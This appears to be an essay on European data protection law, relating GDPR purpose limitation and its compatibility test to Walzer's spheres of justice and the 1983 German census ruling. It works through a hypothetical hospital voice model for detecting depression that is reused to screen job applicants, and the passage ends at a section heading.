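# Purpose limitation in European data protection law and the reuse of personal data by trained AI models

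## Separate social spheres, purpose limitation and trained models

Purpose limitation is a principle in Article 5(1)(b) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main statute on personal data. An organisation must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and must not later process them in a way incompatible with those purposes. For example, a shop that takes a customer's address to deliver a sofa cannot simply pass the address to a firm that rates people's creditworthiness by neighbourhood.

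Political philosophers have defended a similar but broader idea, that a person's standing in one area of social life, such as wealth or health, should not decide what that person gets in another. Passing a medical file from a hospital to an employer usually violates both this idea and the legal rule. Machine learning makes it possible to violate one without the other, because developers can train a model on one group's records, delete the records, and give the model to someone who uses it to make decisions about different people.

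### Walzer's spheres of justice

The philosophical idea of separate social spheres comes from *Spheres of Justice* (1983) by the American political theorist Michael Walzer. He wrote it partly in answer to John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) proposed two principles to regulate the distribution of all basic social goods. According to *Michael Walzer's Republican Theory of Distributive Justice* (Knoll, 2019), Walzer thought the goods people share out, such as membership, security, free time, education, recognition and political power, were too varied for so few principles. He kept one universal procedural rule, that each good should be distributed by the criteria valid for its own sphere.

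Those criteria come from what the good means to the people who share it out. In a society like Walzer's own, medical treatment should go to those who need it, political office to those who win elections, and money to whoever earns it in free exchange. A sphere is a kind of good together with the standard for distributing it, which comes from how a society understands that good.

Walzer objects to one good overriding the standards of the others. He calls a good dominant if having it lets people command a wide range of other goods. Dominance differs from monopoly, which is one group's control of a good. Most egalitarians attack monopoly by trying to give everyone the same amount of some important good, usually money. Walzer calls this aim simple equality and thinks it both unstable and misdirected. Equal sums would not stay equal for long once people began to trade, and as long as money could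 buy everything else, each new inequality of money would spread into medicine, schooling and politics. He would instead allow considerable inequality within each sphere but stop it from spreading to the others.

The tool for this is the blocked exchange, a ban in law or custom on converting one good into another. People may not sell their votes, and a rich patient may not buy a place at the head of the queue for a transplant. Where enough of these bans hold, the result is what Walzer calls complex equality. If one citizen beats another to political office, the two are unequal in politics, but they are not unequal in general as long as the office doesn't bring its holder better medical care, better schools for the children or special business opportunities. Walzer's formal definition covers losses as well as gains. A citizen's standing in one sphere should not undercut their standing in another,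 which matters for anyone whose bad luck in one sphere, such as an illness, threatens to disadvantage them elsewhere.

Knoll argues that a society in which most goods are unequally shared can still be equal in freedom, if nobody holds the means of dominating anybody else. Those means have changed over time. Walzer names birth, landed wealth, capital, education, divine grace and state power as goods that have each been a means of domination in some society.

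The theory depends heavily on convention. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books summarised it as holding that our conventions assign goods to spheres and supply their "social meaning". The theory gives firmer answers where people agree on what a good is for than where they disagree. Most people would say that skill should decide who gets a surgeon's job, but they might disagree about whether a surgeon's history of depression belongs to medicine alone or also to the hospital's judgement of who can safely operate.

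### Information that crosses a boundary

Walzer was writing about goods such as money and office. The Dutch philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven carried the argument over to information. Debates about privacy, on the account that van den Hoven (2009), in *Information Technology, Privacy, and the Protection of Personal Data*, gives of them, get stuck on what privacy is, and it is more useful to ask directly what moral reasons there are for restricting access to data about people. The chapter counts four types. One is the prevention of harm, as when a thief uses someone's details to empty a bank account. Another concerns unfair bargains, in which consumers give up data without knowing what the data are worth. The Walzerian reason is what van den Hoven calls informational injustice: disrespect for the boundaries between spheres in the way information moves. (The last is moral autonomy.)

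In the central example, many people are content for doctors and researchers to use their medical data to cure disease, whether their own or a stranger's, but object when someone uses the same data to discriminate against them at work, refuse them a mortgage or keep them out of political office. They object to the use of medical information to settle a matter that belongs to another sphere, rather than to a loss of secrecy, since they have already let others see the data.

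Van den Hoven's chapter gives two smaller examples. A librarian who knew a reader's cholesterol level might recommend a book on low-fat cooking, and a doctor who knew that a patient had borrowed a book on AIDS might ask some useful questions. Van den Hoven expects the reader and the patient to object even though both could well benefit, which means that informational injustice does not depend on anyone coming to harm.

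Blocked exchanges also have a counterpart here. When a social security agency outsources part of its work to a commercial bank, the bank can put software barriers between the staff who do the public work and the staff who sell loans. Van den Hoven treats this as Walzer's art of separation applied to data, and expressly connects it to the legal principle of purpose specification and use limitation.

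Helen Nissenbaum, an American philosopher of technology, developed the best-known theory of this kind, which she called contextual integrity. Information always passes in some context, such as a consultation, a classroom or a friendship, and each context has its own norms. Norms of appropriateness govern what kind of information belongs there. For example, a doctor may ask about a person's drinking, but a bank clerk may not. Norms of distribution govern how information may be passed on, for instance in confidence or by legal compulsion. A flow of information respects privacy as long as it meets both kinds of norm. In later work Nissenbaum described a flow by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the terms on which it passes, so changing any one of these can make an acceptable flow unacceptable.

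The theory explains why "public or private?" is often the wrong question to ask about a piece of information, but it shares Walzer's difficulty. Van den Hoven objects that Nissenbaum doesn't explain what the boundaries between contexts are. He argues that because people dispute these boundaries and they keep shifting, the idea of separate contexts is "practically empty" without such an explanation. His own remedy is to specify, case by case, who may do what with which record. The designers of a hospital's computer system, for example, can specify that a janitor may not print patient files and a nurse may not alter laboratory results. This works inside one institution with one administrator, but it is less clear who would write the rules for dealings between a hospital, a software company and an employer. Nissenbaum's fuller version of the theory does offer a test for new practices, which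 is whether they serve the ends and values of the context better than the old ones did, but people who disagree about those ends will disagree about the result.

### The census judgment and the legal principle

In the year Walzer's book appeared, West Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reached a similar idea through constitutional law. Parliament had ordered a full census that required residents, under threat of a fine, to state their religious membership, source of income, qualifications, workplace, journey to work and housing details. The plan alarmed the public and prompted constitutional complaints. The court suspended the census on 13 April 1983, and according to Deutschlandmuseum's *Stop the census! Badge*, the government could not hold a modified one until 1987.

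The final ruling, the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983), recognised a right to "informational self-determination". The court derived it from the German constitution's provisions on human dignity and the free development of personality. It reasoned that computers can store details about a person indefinitely, retrieve them within seconds and combine them with details from elsewhere. People who cannot tell who knows what about them will try not to attract attention, and may, for example, stay away from a demonstration. In the court's view, this harms both those people and democracy, which depends on citizens taking part.

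The court concluded that the seriousness of an intrusion depends decisively on what the state can do with the information, not just on what kind of information it requests. Because any detail may gain new significance when combined with other data, no data are insignificant any longer. The legislature must therefore specify precisely the purposes for which authorities may use personal data that people are compelled to provide. Authorities may not stockpile identifiable data for purposes still to be defined, and the law must protect people against other uses, including uses by one agency to assist another. Albers, in *Conceptualising the Protected Interests in Data Protection Law*, sees the 1983 ruling as a shift in German privacy law, from asking whether information originated in a private sphere to giving more weight to the context in which it is used.

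The court made one large exception for statistics, because they serve tasks that nobody can list in advance and a strict purpose limit would defeat them. In return, it required statistical offices to keep individual answers confidential, protect them from outside access and anonymise them as soon as possible. The GDPR keeps a similar exception for both research and statistics.

Most of the census survived on these terms, but the judges struck down the provisions that let the returns leave the statistical system. One of them allowed municipalities to compare census answers with the civil register, the official list of residents, and correct the register accordingly. Registration offices pass their entries on to many other authorities, so no citizen could foresee where an answer would end up. Parliament had tried to address this worry by forbidding officials to use the information against the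 person who had supplied it. The judges thought the ban could not provide the protection it promised, because authorities that later received an entry would be unable to recognise that it had come from the census, and so could not comply (full German text reproduced by the activist group freiheitsfoo, 2013).

The phrase "informational separation of powers" (*informationelle Gewaltenteilung*) comes from a passage in the same text on municipalities. The Act let them receive census data, including names, for their own statistical work. This formally limited the purpose, but many municipalities had no statistical office, the officials who would handle the data had other duties towards the same residents, and "statistical" was loose enough to cover all sorts of urban planning. The court held that a stated purpose was not enough and that municipalities had to separate their statistics organisationally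 from their other tasks. Just as the ordinary separation of powers stops one body from making, applying and judging the law, the informational version stops the state from pooling everything its offices know.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 24 April 2013* (2013), on a joint counter-terrorism database, derived a principle of separation between police and intelligence services from fundamental rights and set stricter conditions for data sharing between them. Ten years later, BvD (2023), the German professional association of data protection officers, wrote that current legislation was beginning to neglect the principle of the separation of informational powers.

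Purpose limitation is slightly older than the judgment, having appeared in guidelines of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development in 1980 and in a Council of Europe convention in 1981. The German court added a constitutional reason for it, and Albers credits the ruling with a significant influence on data protection and its principles. The EU wrote the rule into a directive in 1995 and into the GDPR in 2016. It now binds companies as well as the state, which changes who sets the purposes. In the census case the legislature had to set them publicly and subject to court review, whereas under the GDPR the task often falls to the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data.

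Personal data are information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Albers points out that the link to a person depends on what else people know and what they might do with the information, so it is not an intrinsic property of the data. Van den Hoven worries that this leaves a gap in protection. Investigators and marketers can keep a long file on "the owner of a blue Ford" without knowing who that is, and a single added fact can suddenly make the file point to one individual. If the data count as personal only from that moment, the file is unprotected in the earlier stages.

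A controller also needs a lawful basis, which must be one of the six grounds in Article 6(1) of the GDPR: the person's consent, a contract, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party. Health data and certain other sensitive data, which the law calls special-category data, need a further justification under Article 9. Lawful basis and purpose limitation are separate requirements, and a controller must meet both. A clinic that has a patient's consent to a study has a lawful basis for the study, but that consent does not permit every later use of the results. Lawyers call the use of data for a new purpose "further processing". Article 6(4) lists the factors for deciding whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one. Fresh consent or certain statutes can replace that assessment.

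### From recordings to parameters

Suppose psychiatric patients at a university hospital give voice recordings for research into depression. A clinician notes for each recording whether the patient was depressed at the time. The researchers use the recordings and notes to build a model that estimates, from speech alone, whether a speaker is depressed. Some years later an employer obtains the model, runs it on recorded interviews with job applicants and rejects those with high scores. None of the applicants was a patient in the study.

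A model of this kind is a formula with adjustable numbers in it, called parameters. A very small version shows how it works. Software first turns each recording into two measurements: $x_1$, how long the speaker pauses, and $x_2$, how much the pitch varies, both relative to the average. The model combines them into a probability of depression:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b)}}$$

The parameters are $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$. At the start all three are zero, so the formula gives 0.5 for everybody and is useless.

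Training corrects the formula one example at a time. Suppose a patient whom the clinician found depressed pauses more than average ($x_1 = 1.2$) and speaks in a flatter tone ($x_2 = -0.8$). The right answer is 1 and the formula gives 0.5, so the error is 0.5. The training program shifts each weight by a small fraction of the error, say a tenth, multiplied by the matching measurement. That moves $w_1$ from 0 to 0.06 and $w_2$ from 0 to −0.04, while $b$ rises to 0.05. Long pauses now raise the estimate a little and lively pitch lowers it. Each further recording shifts the numbers again, and after many passes through all the recordings in the training data, the numbers settle at values that give fairly good answers, for example $w_1 = 0.9$, $w_2 = -0.7$ and $b = -0.4$. Saying that the model has "learned" to detect depression means that the program has found these values.

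Running the model on someone new is a separate operation that takes much less computation. An applicant speaks in an interview, and the software measures $x_1 = 1.0$ and $x_2 = -0.5$. The sum in the exponent is 0.85, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.70. The parameters do not change, and the computer does not look up any patient. The applicant's recording is deployment data, which people supply to a model in use. The 0.70 is an inferred attribute, a conclusion about the applicant that nobody had recorded beforehand. It may be wrong, since many people pause and speak flatly because interviews make them nervous.

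The hospital can now delete every recording and the model will work exactly as before, because it uses only the applicant's voice and its three numbers, which are stored in a different file. No part of $w_1$ can be removed as a particular patient's contribution, because training on each patient adjusted the same three numbers, and each adjustment depended on the earlier ones. The straightforward way to remove one patient's influence is to train the model again without that patient, which requires the other patients' recordings.

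Working models differ from this one mostly in size. They have millions or billions of parameters, and they usually learn which measurements of the sound to use instead of relying on two chosen by a researcher. A model that large can sometimes retain particular training examples in recoverable form, which engineers call memorisation, whereas three numbers cannot hold anyone's voice. Many current systems are also general-purpose models, which developers train without one fixed task and users then apply to many. When such a model is trained, there may be no hiring tool or other specific use to name.

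Albers criticises the census judgment for describing the new right largely as control over one's own data, on the pattern of property. This encourages people to imagine data as an object that stays the same when one person passes it to another. The criticism fits the example well. Recordings do behave a little like such an object, since a hospital can lock them up, lend them or destroy them. But the employer receives something the researchers made from the recordings, and it becomes significant for an applicant only when the applicant speaks.

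The example contains two sets of personal data, each with its own purpose, linked by the model's parameters. The patients gave recordings for research, which raises the question of whether making or supplying a hiring tool is compatible with that purpose. The applicants gave interviews so that the employer could judge their answers, and the same question arises about testing them for depression.

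### Purposes and spheres compared

In van den Hoven's medical cases, the person who gave the information is also the person harmed by its use in another sphere, so a rule about data and a rule about spheres have much the same effect. When the patients and the applicants are different people, the choice between the two rules matters a great deal.

Controllers write their own purposes, which must be specified, explicit and legitimate. The hospital might write "research into speech and depression", or something wider. The employer might tell applicants before the interview that it records them to assess their psychological resilience. Running the model then carries out the purpose for which the employer collected the recordings, so it is not further processing and the bar on incompatible reuse does not apply. Other rules may still stand in the way, above all those on health data. An employer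 cannot move a sphere boundary by rewording a notice, because the boundary depends on what people in general understand jobs and medicine to be for. But that shared understanding is not written down anywhere, so the boundary is vaguer than a stated purpose, which a regulator can read and compare with what the controller did.

The census judgment falls somewhere between the two. The judges objected to the register comparison not only because the Act was poorly drafted but also because it tried to combine statistics with administration, which they regarded as tending to be incompatible whatever Parliament wrote. That reasoning is close to Walzer's. But they left open whether Parliament could have expressly authorised a direct transfer of census data, so the ruling does not establish that the legislature has no power to move the boundary.

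Purpose limitation and Walzer's separate spheres also treat consent differently. Under the GDPR, if a patient validly consents to a new purpose, that purpose is permissible whether or not it is compatible with the original one. Most of Walzer's blocked exchanges, however, are bans on deals between willing parties. The buyer and seller of a vote both consent, but the sale is still unjust because of what it does to voting. The hospital could explain to its patients that a company wants to build a hiring tool, and get every patient's agreement. This would answer the patients' complaint about their recordings, but it would not help the applicants, because the patients cannot consent for them. For Walzer, the applicants' own consent would not settle the matter either, even if it were free, which is doubtful when refusing may lose someone the job. If health should not decide who gets work, it is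 still the wrong criterion when a candidate agrees to its use.

Both differences arise because purpose limitation governs what controllers do with data, while separation of spheres governs the criteria by which people receive jobs, treatment, credit or office. Data matter to separation of spheres only as one means by which a criterion from another sphere can enter. Tamar Sharon and colleagues have applied the idea to technology companies in this sense, using the term "sphere transgressions". A university that gives a place to a donor's child lets money influence education without reusing anybody's data. The employer lets illness influence hiring, and would do so just as much if the model had been trained on recordings of actors reading scripts, or of patients who had agreed to every use. Conversely, if the hospital used the depression recordings to study Parkinson's disease without asking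 anyone, it might well breach purpose limitation, depending on how the research concession applied. On Walzer's view it would not have crossed a boundary, since the recordings would still be serving medicine.

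## How the compatibility test applies to training a model

Suppose the hospital in the depression example recorded its patients only to treat them, and now wants to train the model on those recordings. It must first determine whether training is compatible with treatment. The fullest official guidance on this is the Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013). The Working Party was the advisory body of Europe's data protection authorities until the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) replaced it in 2018. Its opinion interprets the 1995 directive and does not bind the courts, but the GDPR states purpose limitation in almost the same words, and scholars still use the opinion.

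### Stating the purpose

A controller must decide on its purposes by the time it collects the data. The Working Party wanted each purpose to be detailed enough for others to tell which kinds of processing it covers. By that standard, "marketing purposes", "improving users' experience" and "future research" are usually too vague. The detail required depends on the setting. A small-town shop that keeps a few facts about local customers can give less detail than a retailer that sells across Europe and runs complex analytics on what people buy. A longer notice isn't always better, since lawyers may fill it with disclaimers.

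When a notice is vague or misleading, according to the Working Party, one has to reconstruct the real purpose from the facts and from what people could reasonably have understood. This limits controllers' power over their own purposes. If the hospital's admission form mentioned "improving our services", the hospital would still have to consider how a psychiatric patient would have understood those words.

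Funta and Kohlenz (2026), in *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR*, examined the use of machine learning in sales and concluded that machine learning is not a specific enough purpose in itself. It is a technique, and a controller cannot foresee at the time of collection what the technique will find or what will follow from it. On this view the hospital would have to state what the model is for, such as helping its own clinicians to detect depression from speech. (The developer of a general-purpose model has no single task to name, and lawyers disagree about how broadly it may describe its purpose.)

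### When a new use needs the test

The Working Party counted everything done with data after collection, even storage, as further processing, but thought that most of it clearly passes the compatibility test. Its example is a retailer that uses a customer's address and bank details each week to deliver a box of organic vegetables and take payment. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has since taken a simpler approach, in which the question of compatibility arises only if the new purpose differs from the original one.

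Under *Ensuring the lawfulness of the data processing* (2024), by the French data protection authority (CNIL), a controller that wants to turn its own data into a training dataset must apply the compatibility test if it did not foresee this use, or did not tell people about it, when it collected the data. If it did tell them, it does not need the test, even if training was only a secondary purpose. A company can therefore avoid the test by announcing at sign-up that it will train models on customers' data, but it must still show that this purpose is specific and legitimate and that it has a lawful basis.

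Developers often reuse data several times, for instance to train one model, check it, and then train another. Funta and Kohlenz argue that each use must be compatible with the original purpose of collection, not just with the previous use. The GDPR's wording supports them, since Articles 5(1)(b) and 6(4) both refer to the purposes for which the data were collected. If each use only had to be compatible with the previous one, a controller could gradually move far from the original purpose. A hospital could go from treatment to speech research, then to a screening tool for clinics, a wellness product for companies and finally a hiring tool, with each use fairly close to the one before.

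In *Data Repurposing through Compatibility*, the computer scientist Asia Biega (2023) argues for requiring the test more often, because a purpose can change even when the task does not. A film service may replace its recommendation algorithm with a more powerful one, gain many users from a new group, or merge two datasets about the same people. Any of these can change what the system can infer. Earlier research on Wikipedia, which Biega cites, found that predictions about people who had stopped contributing became more accurate over time because other people kept contributing. Biega therefore proposes continuous monitoring, with a full assessment whenever measures such as the accuracy of sensitive predictions change significantly. This may be good practice, but it goes beyond the usual reading of the law. Funta and Kohlenz, for example, hold that a change in technical means alone does not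 make processing for the same purpose unlawful.

### The five factors

The test in Article 6(4) came out of a dispute over the draft GDPR. The European Commission's 2012 proposal would have let a controller process data for an incompatible purpose as long as it had any lawful basis other than its own legitimate interests. The Working Party objected that controllers could then always get around incompatibility by finding a new lawful basis. It asked legislators to delete the provision and adopt a list of factors for assessing compatibility. The final text includes such a list, and controllers can skip the assessment only when they rely on consent or certain statutes.

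The factors in the compatibility test are the link between the original and new purposes, the context of collection, the nature of the data, the possible consequences for the people concerned, and the safeguards. The GDPR gives them no weights and allows a controller to consider others.

To assess the link between the original purpose and the later one, the Working Party wanted controllers to compare the substance of the two purposes and not just their wording. Comparing only the wording would encourage controllers to draft broad purposes in advance. A later use may be implied in the original purpose, be its logical next step, or have no connection to it. The further the later use is from the original purpose, the harder it is to justify.

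On context, the Working Party considered what a reasonable person in the same situation would expect. That depends on the relationship between the person and the organisation using their data, including whether the person had to provide the data and how easily they could have gone elsewhere. A doctor's or lawyer's professional status can create an expectation of stricter confidentiality.

**Nature of the data.** The more sensitive the data, the less room there is to reuse it. Inference can make ordinary data sensitive. In one example from the Working Party's opinion, a department store analyses loyalty-card purchases to predict which customers are pregnant, and a father learns of his teenage daughter's pregnancy after advertisements for baby products reach the family home. The Working Party saw strong signs of incompatibility, although each purchase was innocuous. It was far less concerned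 about a gardening chain that predicted when customers would need a new lawnmower, explained how it did so and let them opt in.

The compatibility test considers the **consequences** of the new processing, both good and bad, including the distress of losing control over personal information. The Working Party included decisions that third parties might later take. But Article 6(4) refers to consequences "for data subjects", the people whose data the controller is processing. When the hospital trains its model, those people are the patients. On a literal reading, this factor therefore excludes harm to a job applicant whom the model later assesses.

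**Safeguards** can compensate for weaknesses elsewhere in the compatibility test. They include pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes), encryption, and giving people better information and a chance to object. The Working Party put particular weight on functional separation, meaning measures that stop anyone from using the data to make decisions about the people they describe.

A single consideration can outweigh several others. In another of the opinion's examples, a school gives pupils' contact details to a charity that teaches children to use the internet safely. The charity's purpose is close to the school's and the children would benefit, but the Working Party leaned towards finding the disclosure incompatible because the school itself could have told the parents about the course.

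The Court of Justice applied the factors in *Digi* (C-77/21), decided in October 2022. Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, had a server fault in 2018 and copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database to find and correct errors, but did not delete the copy afterwards. In September 2019 an ethical hacker got into the database and alerted the company, and the Hungarian authority later fined Digi.

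The Court required a "concrete, logical and sufficiently close link" between the original purpose and the later use, so that the later use would stay within customers' legitimate expectations. It saw such a link here, because errors in the customer database could disrupt the service customers had paid for. Nothing suggested that the data were sensitive or that the copying itself had harmed anyone. Subject to the Hungarian court's final assessment, purpose limitation did not forbid the test database. Under the separate rule on storage limitation, Digi could not keep it longer than the tests required.

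A developer might compare training to testing, since both use copied data to make a system work better. The comparison is fairly good if the model detects faults on the network serving the customers whose data trained it. It is much weaker if the company sells the product to others, because the link in *Digi* depended on the service owed to the customers whose data was used.

### Can the link be measured?

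Biega tried to find out how much of the compatibility test a computer could carry out, using 100,000 ratings that 943 people had given to 1,682 films. In the scenario, a service that recommends films in some genres wants to use the existing ratings to recommend films in a new one. The question is whether the new purpose is linked closely enough to the old one.

The first measure needed no personal data. It took the proportion of films in one genre that also carry the label of another. For genres $g_x$ and $g_y$ this is

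$$P(g_y \mid g_x) = \frac{\text{number of films in both } g_x \text{ and } g_y}{\text{number of films in } g_x}$$

Some results were sensible, such as a score of 0.56 for action and adventure, but others were awkward. Animation and children's films scored 0.79, which suggests that a service with animated films could add children's films, though adults without children might wonder why they were getting them. More worryingly, a score of 0.34 gave some support to recommending comedies or adventure films based on ratings for children's films.

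The second measure was the correlation between people's average ratings for two genres. It was 0.73 for drama and romance, and 0.63 for action and thrillers. This measure is closer to what users want, but some people rate everything generously, which raises all the correlations.

Neither measure can decide a case, because nobody knows which score corresponds to legal compatibility. They also work only while the task stays much the same. If a service stops recommending films and starts predicting users' ages, there are no overlapping genres to count. Biega suggests that where no suitable measure can be developed, one should perhaps assume the purposes are incompatible. The hospital's plan is similar because it would turn treatment records into a means of classifying speakers.

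Biega is more hopeful about evidence for some of the other factors. Developers could survey users on whether a system's new behaviour surprises them. They could also train test models to see whether the data reveal people's health or sexual orientation, even if nobody recorded either, and measure how easily someone could re-identify people behind pseudonyms. A person would still have to weigh the results. The question of compatibility would rarely arise if the original purpose were as wide as "develop new services", which Biega found in Google's list of purposes, because almost any training would fall within it. Penalties are rare, perhaps because there is little detailed guidance. In August 2023, Biega found one case citing Article 6(4) in a public database of GDPR enforcement, and the controller in that case had not done the test.

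### Consent, statutes and the lawful basis

The two exceptions to the test, consent and a suitable statute, go back to the 1980 guidelines of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Consent is an exception because the test is largely an estimate of what people would expect and accept, and no estimate is needed when they know about the new use and agree to it. A statute can replace the test because a legislature has decided the matter publicly. The statute must be a necessary and proportionate means to one of the important public objectives listed in Article 23, such as public security or public health. The Working Party thought that such a law should specify at least which data may be processed, by whom, for what purposes and with what safeguards.

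The Working Party gave consent a smaller role, treating it under the directive as a safeguard that could help a new use pass the test. Two of its examples show how much depends on the quality of the consent. In the first, a trekking guide asks former customers whether he may put their holiday photographs on his website and uses only the pictures of those who sign, which is compatible. In the second, a dominant photo-sharing site tells users that it will treat them as having agreed to any use unless they remove their photographs within 30 days, which is very unlikely to be enough. The GDPR's standard for valid consent would lead to the same results.

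Funta and Kohlenz doubt that either exception will help much with machine learning in sales. Better marketing is hardly an important public objective, and customers cannot give specific consent to uses the company cannot yet foresee. The consent objection is weaker for the hospital, which can describe one model with one task.

Lawyers disagree about whether a controller whose new purpose passes the test also needs a separate lawful basis for it under Article 6(1), or can rely on the original one. Recital 50, in the GDPR's explanatory preamble, states that for a compatible purpose "no legal basis separate from that which allowed the collection" is required. Read literally, this allows controllers to rely on the original basis.

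The CNIL takes the opposite view, as do Funta and Kohlenz, and as the Working Party did under the directive. Their main argument comes from Article 8(2) of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which ranks above the GDPR. The article requires fair processing "for specified purposes and on the basis of" consent or another legitimate basis laid down by law (quoted in Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019, *The European Union general data protection regulation*). Funta and Kohlenz read the "and" as creating two separate conditions. They argue that Article 6(4) only determines how far a purpose may change and does not itself permit any processing.

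The view that training needs its own lawful basis seems stronger, because a recital cannot override the articles, and most lawful bases cover only what is necessary for a particular purpose. A recording may be necessary to treat a patient, but training a model on it is not. The practical difference is smaller where the original basis was a legitimate interest that also covers the new use. In any case, a cautious controller will identify a basis for training and record it.

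### General trends and decisions about individuals

The Working Party distinguished two ways an organisation might reuse a large dataset. The first is to look for trends and correlations, which may well be compatible with the original purpose if functional separation is effective. The second is to analyse or predict the behaviour of particular customers and act on the result. The Working Party thought this would almost always require opt-in consent. It also wanted people to be able to see and correct their profiles and to learn the criteria behind the decisions.

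A trained model is hard to place in this distinction. The hospital looks for a general pattern in the patients' recordings, and an employer then uses the pattern to make decisions about individual applicants. The Working Party's account of functional separation refers to decisions about the "individual data subjects concerned", who are the patients. On that wording, training looks like a search for trends as long as nobody uses the recordings against the patients. But the recital the Working Party was interpreting excluded decisions about "any particular individual", which could include an applicant.

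The GDPR's special rule for research and statistics rests on the same distinction. Under Article 5(1)(b), further processing for scientific or historical research, for statistics, or for archiving in the public interest does not count as incompatible with the original purpose if it complies with Article 89(1). That article requires safeguards, especially measures to minimise the use of personal data. If researchers can achieve their aim with data that no longer identify anyone, they must do so. They may also pseudonymise the data where this does not defeat the purpose.

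Interpretations differ on how strong the concession is. The Working Party, writing about a similar clause in the directive, insisted that it was not a general authorisation and that all the usual factors still mattered in choosing safeguards. It added that the reuse of health data should in principle require consent, with exceptions only in legislation and only for important research that could not be carried out otherwise. The CNIL now describes a presumption of compatibility that makes the test unnecessary if the processing complies with the GDPR and is not used to make decisions about the people concerned. Funta and Kohlenz go further and call the rule a binding classification, because legislators put it in an article rather than a recital. All of them accept that the rest of the GDPR continues to apply.

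The GDPR's allowance for reusing data for statistical purposes gives AI developers little help. Machine learning uses statistical methods, but the CNIL takes a statistical purpose to mean producing aggregate figures for their own sake, not to inform decisions about individuals or groups. A developer trains a model in order to use it. Recital 162 also excludes using statistical results to support decisions about "any particular natural person", which includes both the job applicants and the patients.

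Research is more promising, because under recital 159 the term is to be read broadly and includes technological development and privately funded work, so a company's work can qualify. But if every attempt to build a better product counted as research, hardly any commercial reuse would need the compatibility test. Funta and Kohlenz would exclude recommendation engines, price optimisation and targeted advertising, because these aim to influence individual customers. They would admit a well-governed study of consumer behaviour without commercial exploitation. They report that the EDPB also considers a project's purpose, governance and safeguards, and does not accept analysis as research merely because it uses an advanced technique. The boundary may move, since the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to add a broad definition of research to the GDPR.

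The concession also does not cover the reuse of research data for other purposes. According to the CNIL, a controller that wants to reuse data in this way must either anonymise them first or pass the ordinary compatibility test. It also loses the exemptions that the GDPR grants to researchers. Using treatment data in a research project therefore does not make them freely usable for training.

### Training data obtained from others

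Many developers train models on data that someone else collected. The CNIL divides responsibility between the supplier and the developer. If the supplier collected the data for another purpose, such as providing a service, it must check that passing them on for training is compatible with that purpose. A licence that restricts what the recipient may do with the data can help keep the reuse compatible.

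The developer does not have to repeat the whole investigation, but it may not use a manifestly unlawful dataset. The CNIL advises it to check that the description names a source, that the data do not plainly come from a crime such as a leak, that no authority has ordered their deletion, and that there is no clear doubt about whether the original collection was lawful. Health data and other sensitive data call for further checks. The same minimum checks apply to datasets that anyone can download. Minor faults by the supplier do not automatically make the developer's own use unlawful, but knowingly taking a manifestly illegal dataset may be a criminal offence in France.

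The CNIL recommends that developers who buy data from a broker or another company have a contract that records the source, the context of collection, the lawful basis and what people were told. A developer that relies on consent must be able to prove that people gave it, so a supplier's contractual promise to obtain consent is not enough. The developer also needs a lawful basis of its own and must inform the people in the dataset.

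### The hospital's recordings

The hospital recorded its patients' speech in order to treat them. Assume it now wants to build a tool that its own clinicians can use to screen future patients for depression, and that it has told nobody about the plan.

Both purposes concern the care of people with depression, so there is some link between them. The link is looser than in *Digi*, where the tests protected a service to the same customers whose data the company had copied. Training does not benefit the patients on the recordings, some of whom may have left the hospital years ago. The context also weighs against the hospital, because patients speak to a psychiatrist in confidence, often cannot easily go elsewhere, and few would expect a consultation to become training data. The nature of the data weighs against it too, since the recordings and diagnoses are health data and the Working Party named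 the mentally ill among the people who need special protection.

The likely consequences for these patients are modest if the recordings stay inside the hospital and nobody uses them to make decisions about the speakers. A leak would be serious, though, and some patients would be upset to learn of the project. As safeguards, the hospital could replace names with codes, extract measurements such as pauses and pitch so that the developers never hear the conversations, restrict access, and delete the working copy when training ends. It could also inform the patients and let them object.

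A regulator that followed the Working Party would probably find the training incompatible if the hospital had not notified the patients. The hospital would have an arguable case if it notified them, gave them a real chance to object and used strong technical protection. It would still need a lawful basis, and a justification under Article 9 for using health data. If the plan from the start were to build a tool for employers, the training would have almost no link to the purpose for which the data were collected. The Working Party found incompatibility even where one government department rejected a candidate because of a medical examination that another had ordered two years earlier, although both departments were using the result to judge fitness for work. The reuse harmed that candidate directly, whereas the training would not directly harm the hospital's patients, but the two departments'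 purposes were much closer.

If the patients consent to the use of their recordings for research into speech and depression, the hospital no longer needs the compatibility test for that research and may train the model as part of the study. Explicit consent can also satisfy Article 9. The consent does not cover a hiring tool, which would need fresh consent or would have to pass the compatibility test, which it would very likely fail. If the hospital has no consent but runs a genuine research project with the safeguards of Article 89, the presumption of compatibility can replace the test. The hospital then needs another justification under Article 9, usually a statute on research.

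If the hospital anonymises the data so that nobody can reasonably identify the patients, the data are no longer personal, and purpose limitation does not restrict their use for any purpose, including hiring. But speech is hard to anonymise. A voice can identify its owner, so removing the name from a recording isn't enough, and under the Working Party's approach coded data remain personal while someone has reasonable means of reversing the code. Even a table containing only two measurements and a diagnosis for each patient could still be personal data, because a hospital that kept the original recordings could measure them again and match the rows to names. The hospital would have to round or group the figures until no row pointed to one person, which might make the model less accurate.

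Finally, suppose a software company trains the model. If the company acts only on the hospital's instructions and keeps nothing for itself, the hospital remains the controller and the purpose assessment hardly changes. If the company wants the recordings for its own product, the hospital must justify the transfer as a separate use. A new controller with commercial aims makes the context less favourable and the consequences less predictable, and the school example suggests that the hospital would have to explain why it could not keep the data in-house. A contract limiting the company to a clinical tool would help. The company would also need its own lawful basis and its own justification for using health data. But if the hospital trains the model itself and hands over only the parameters, the rules on transferring personal data apply only if the parameters count as personal data.

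## The view that existing law already covers later uses of a model

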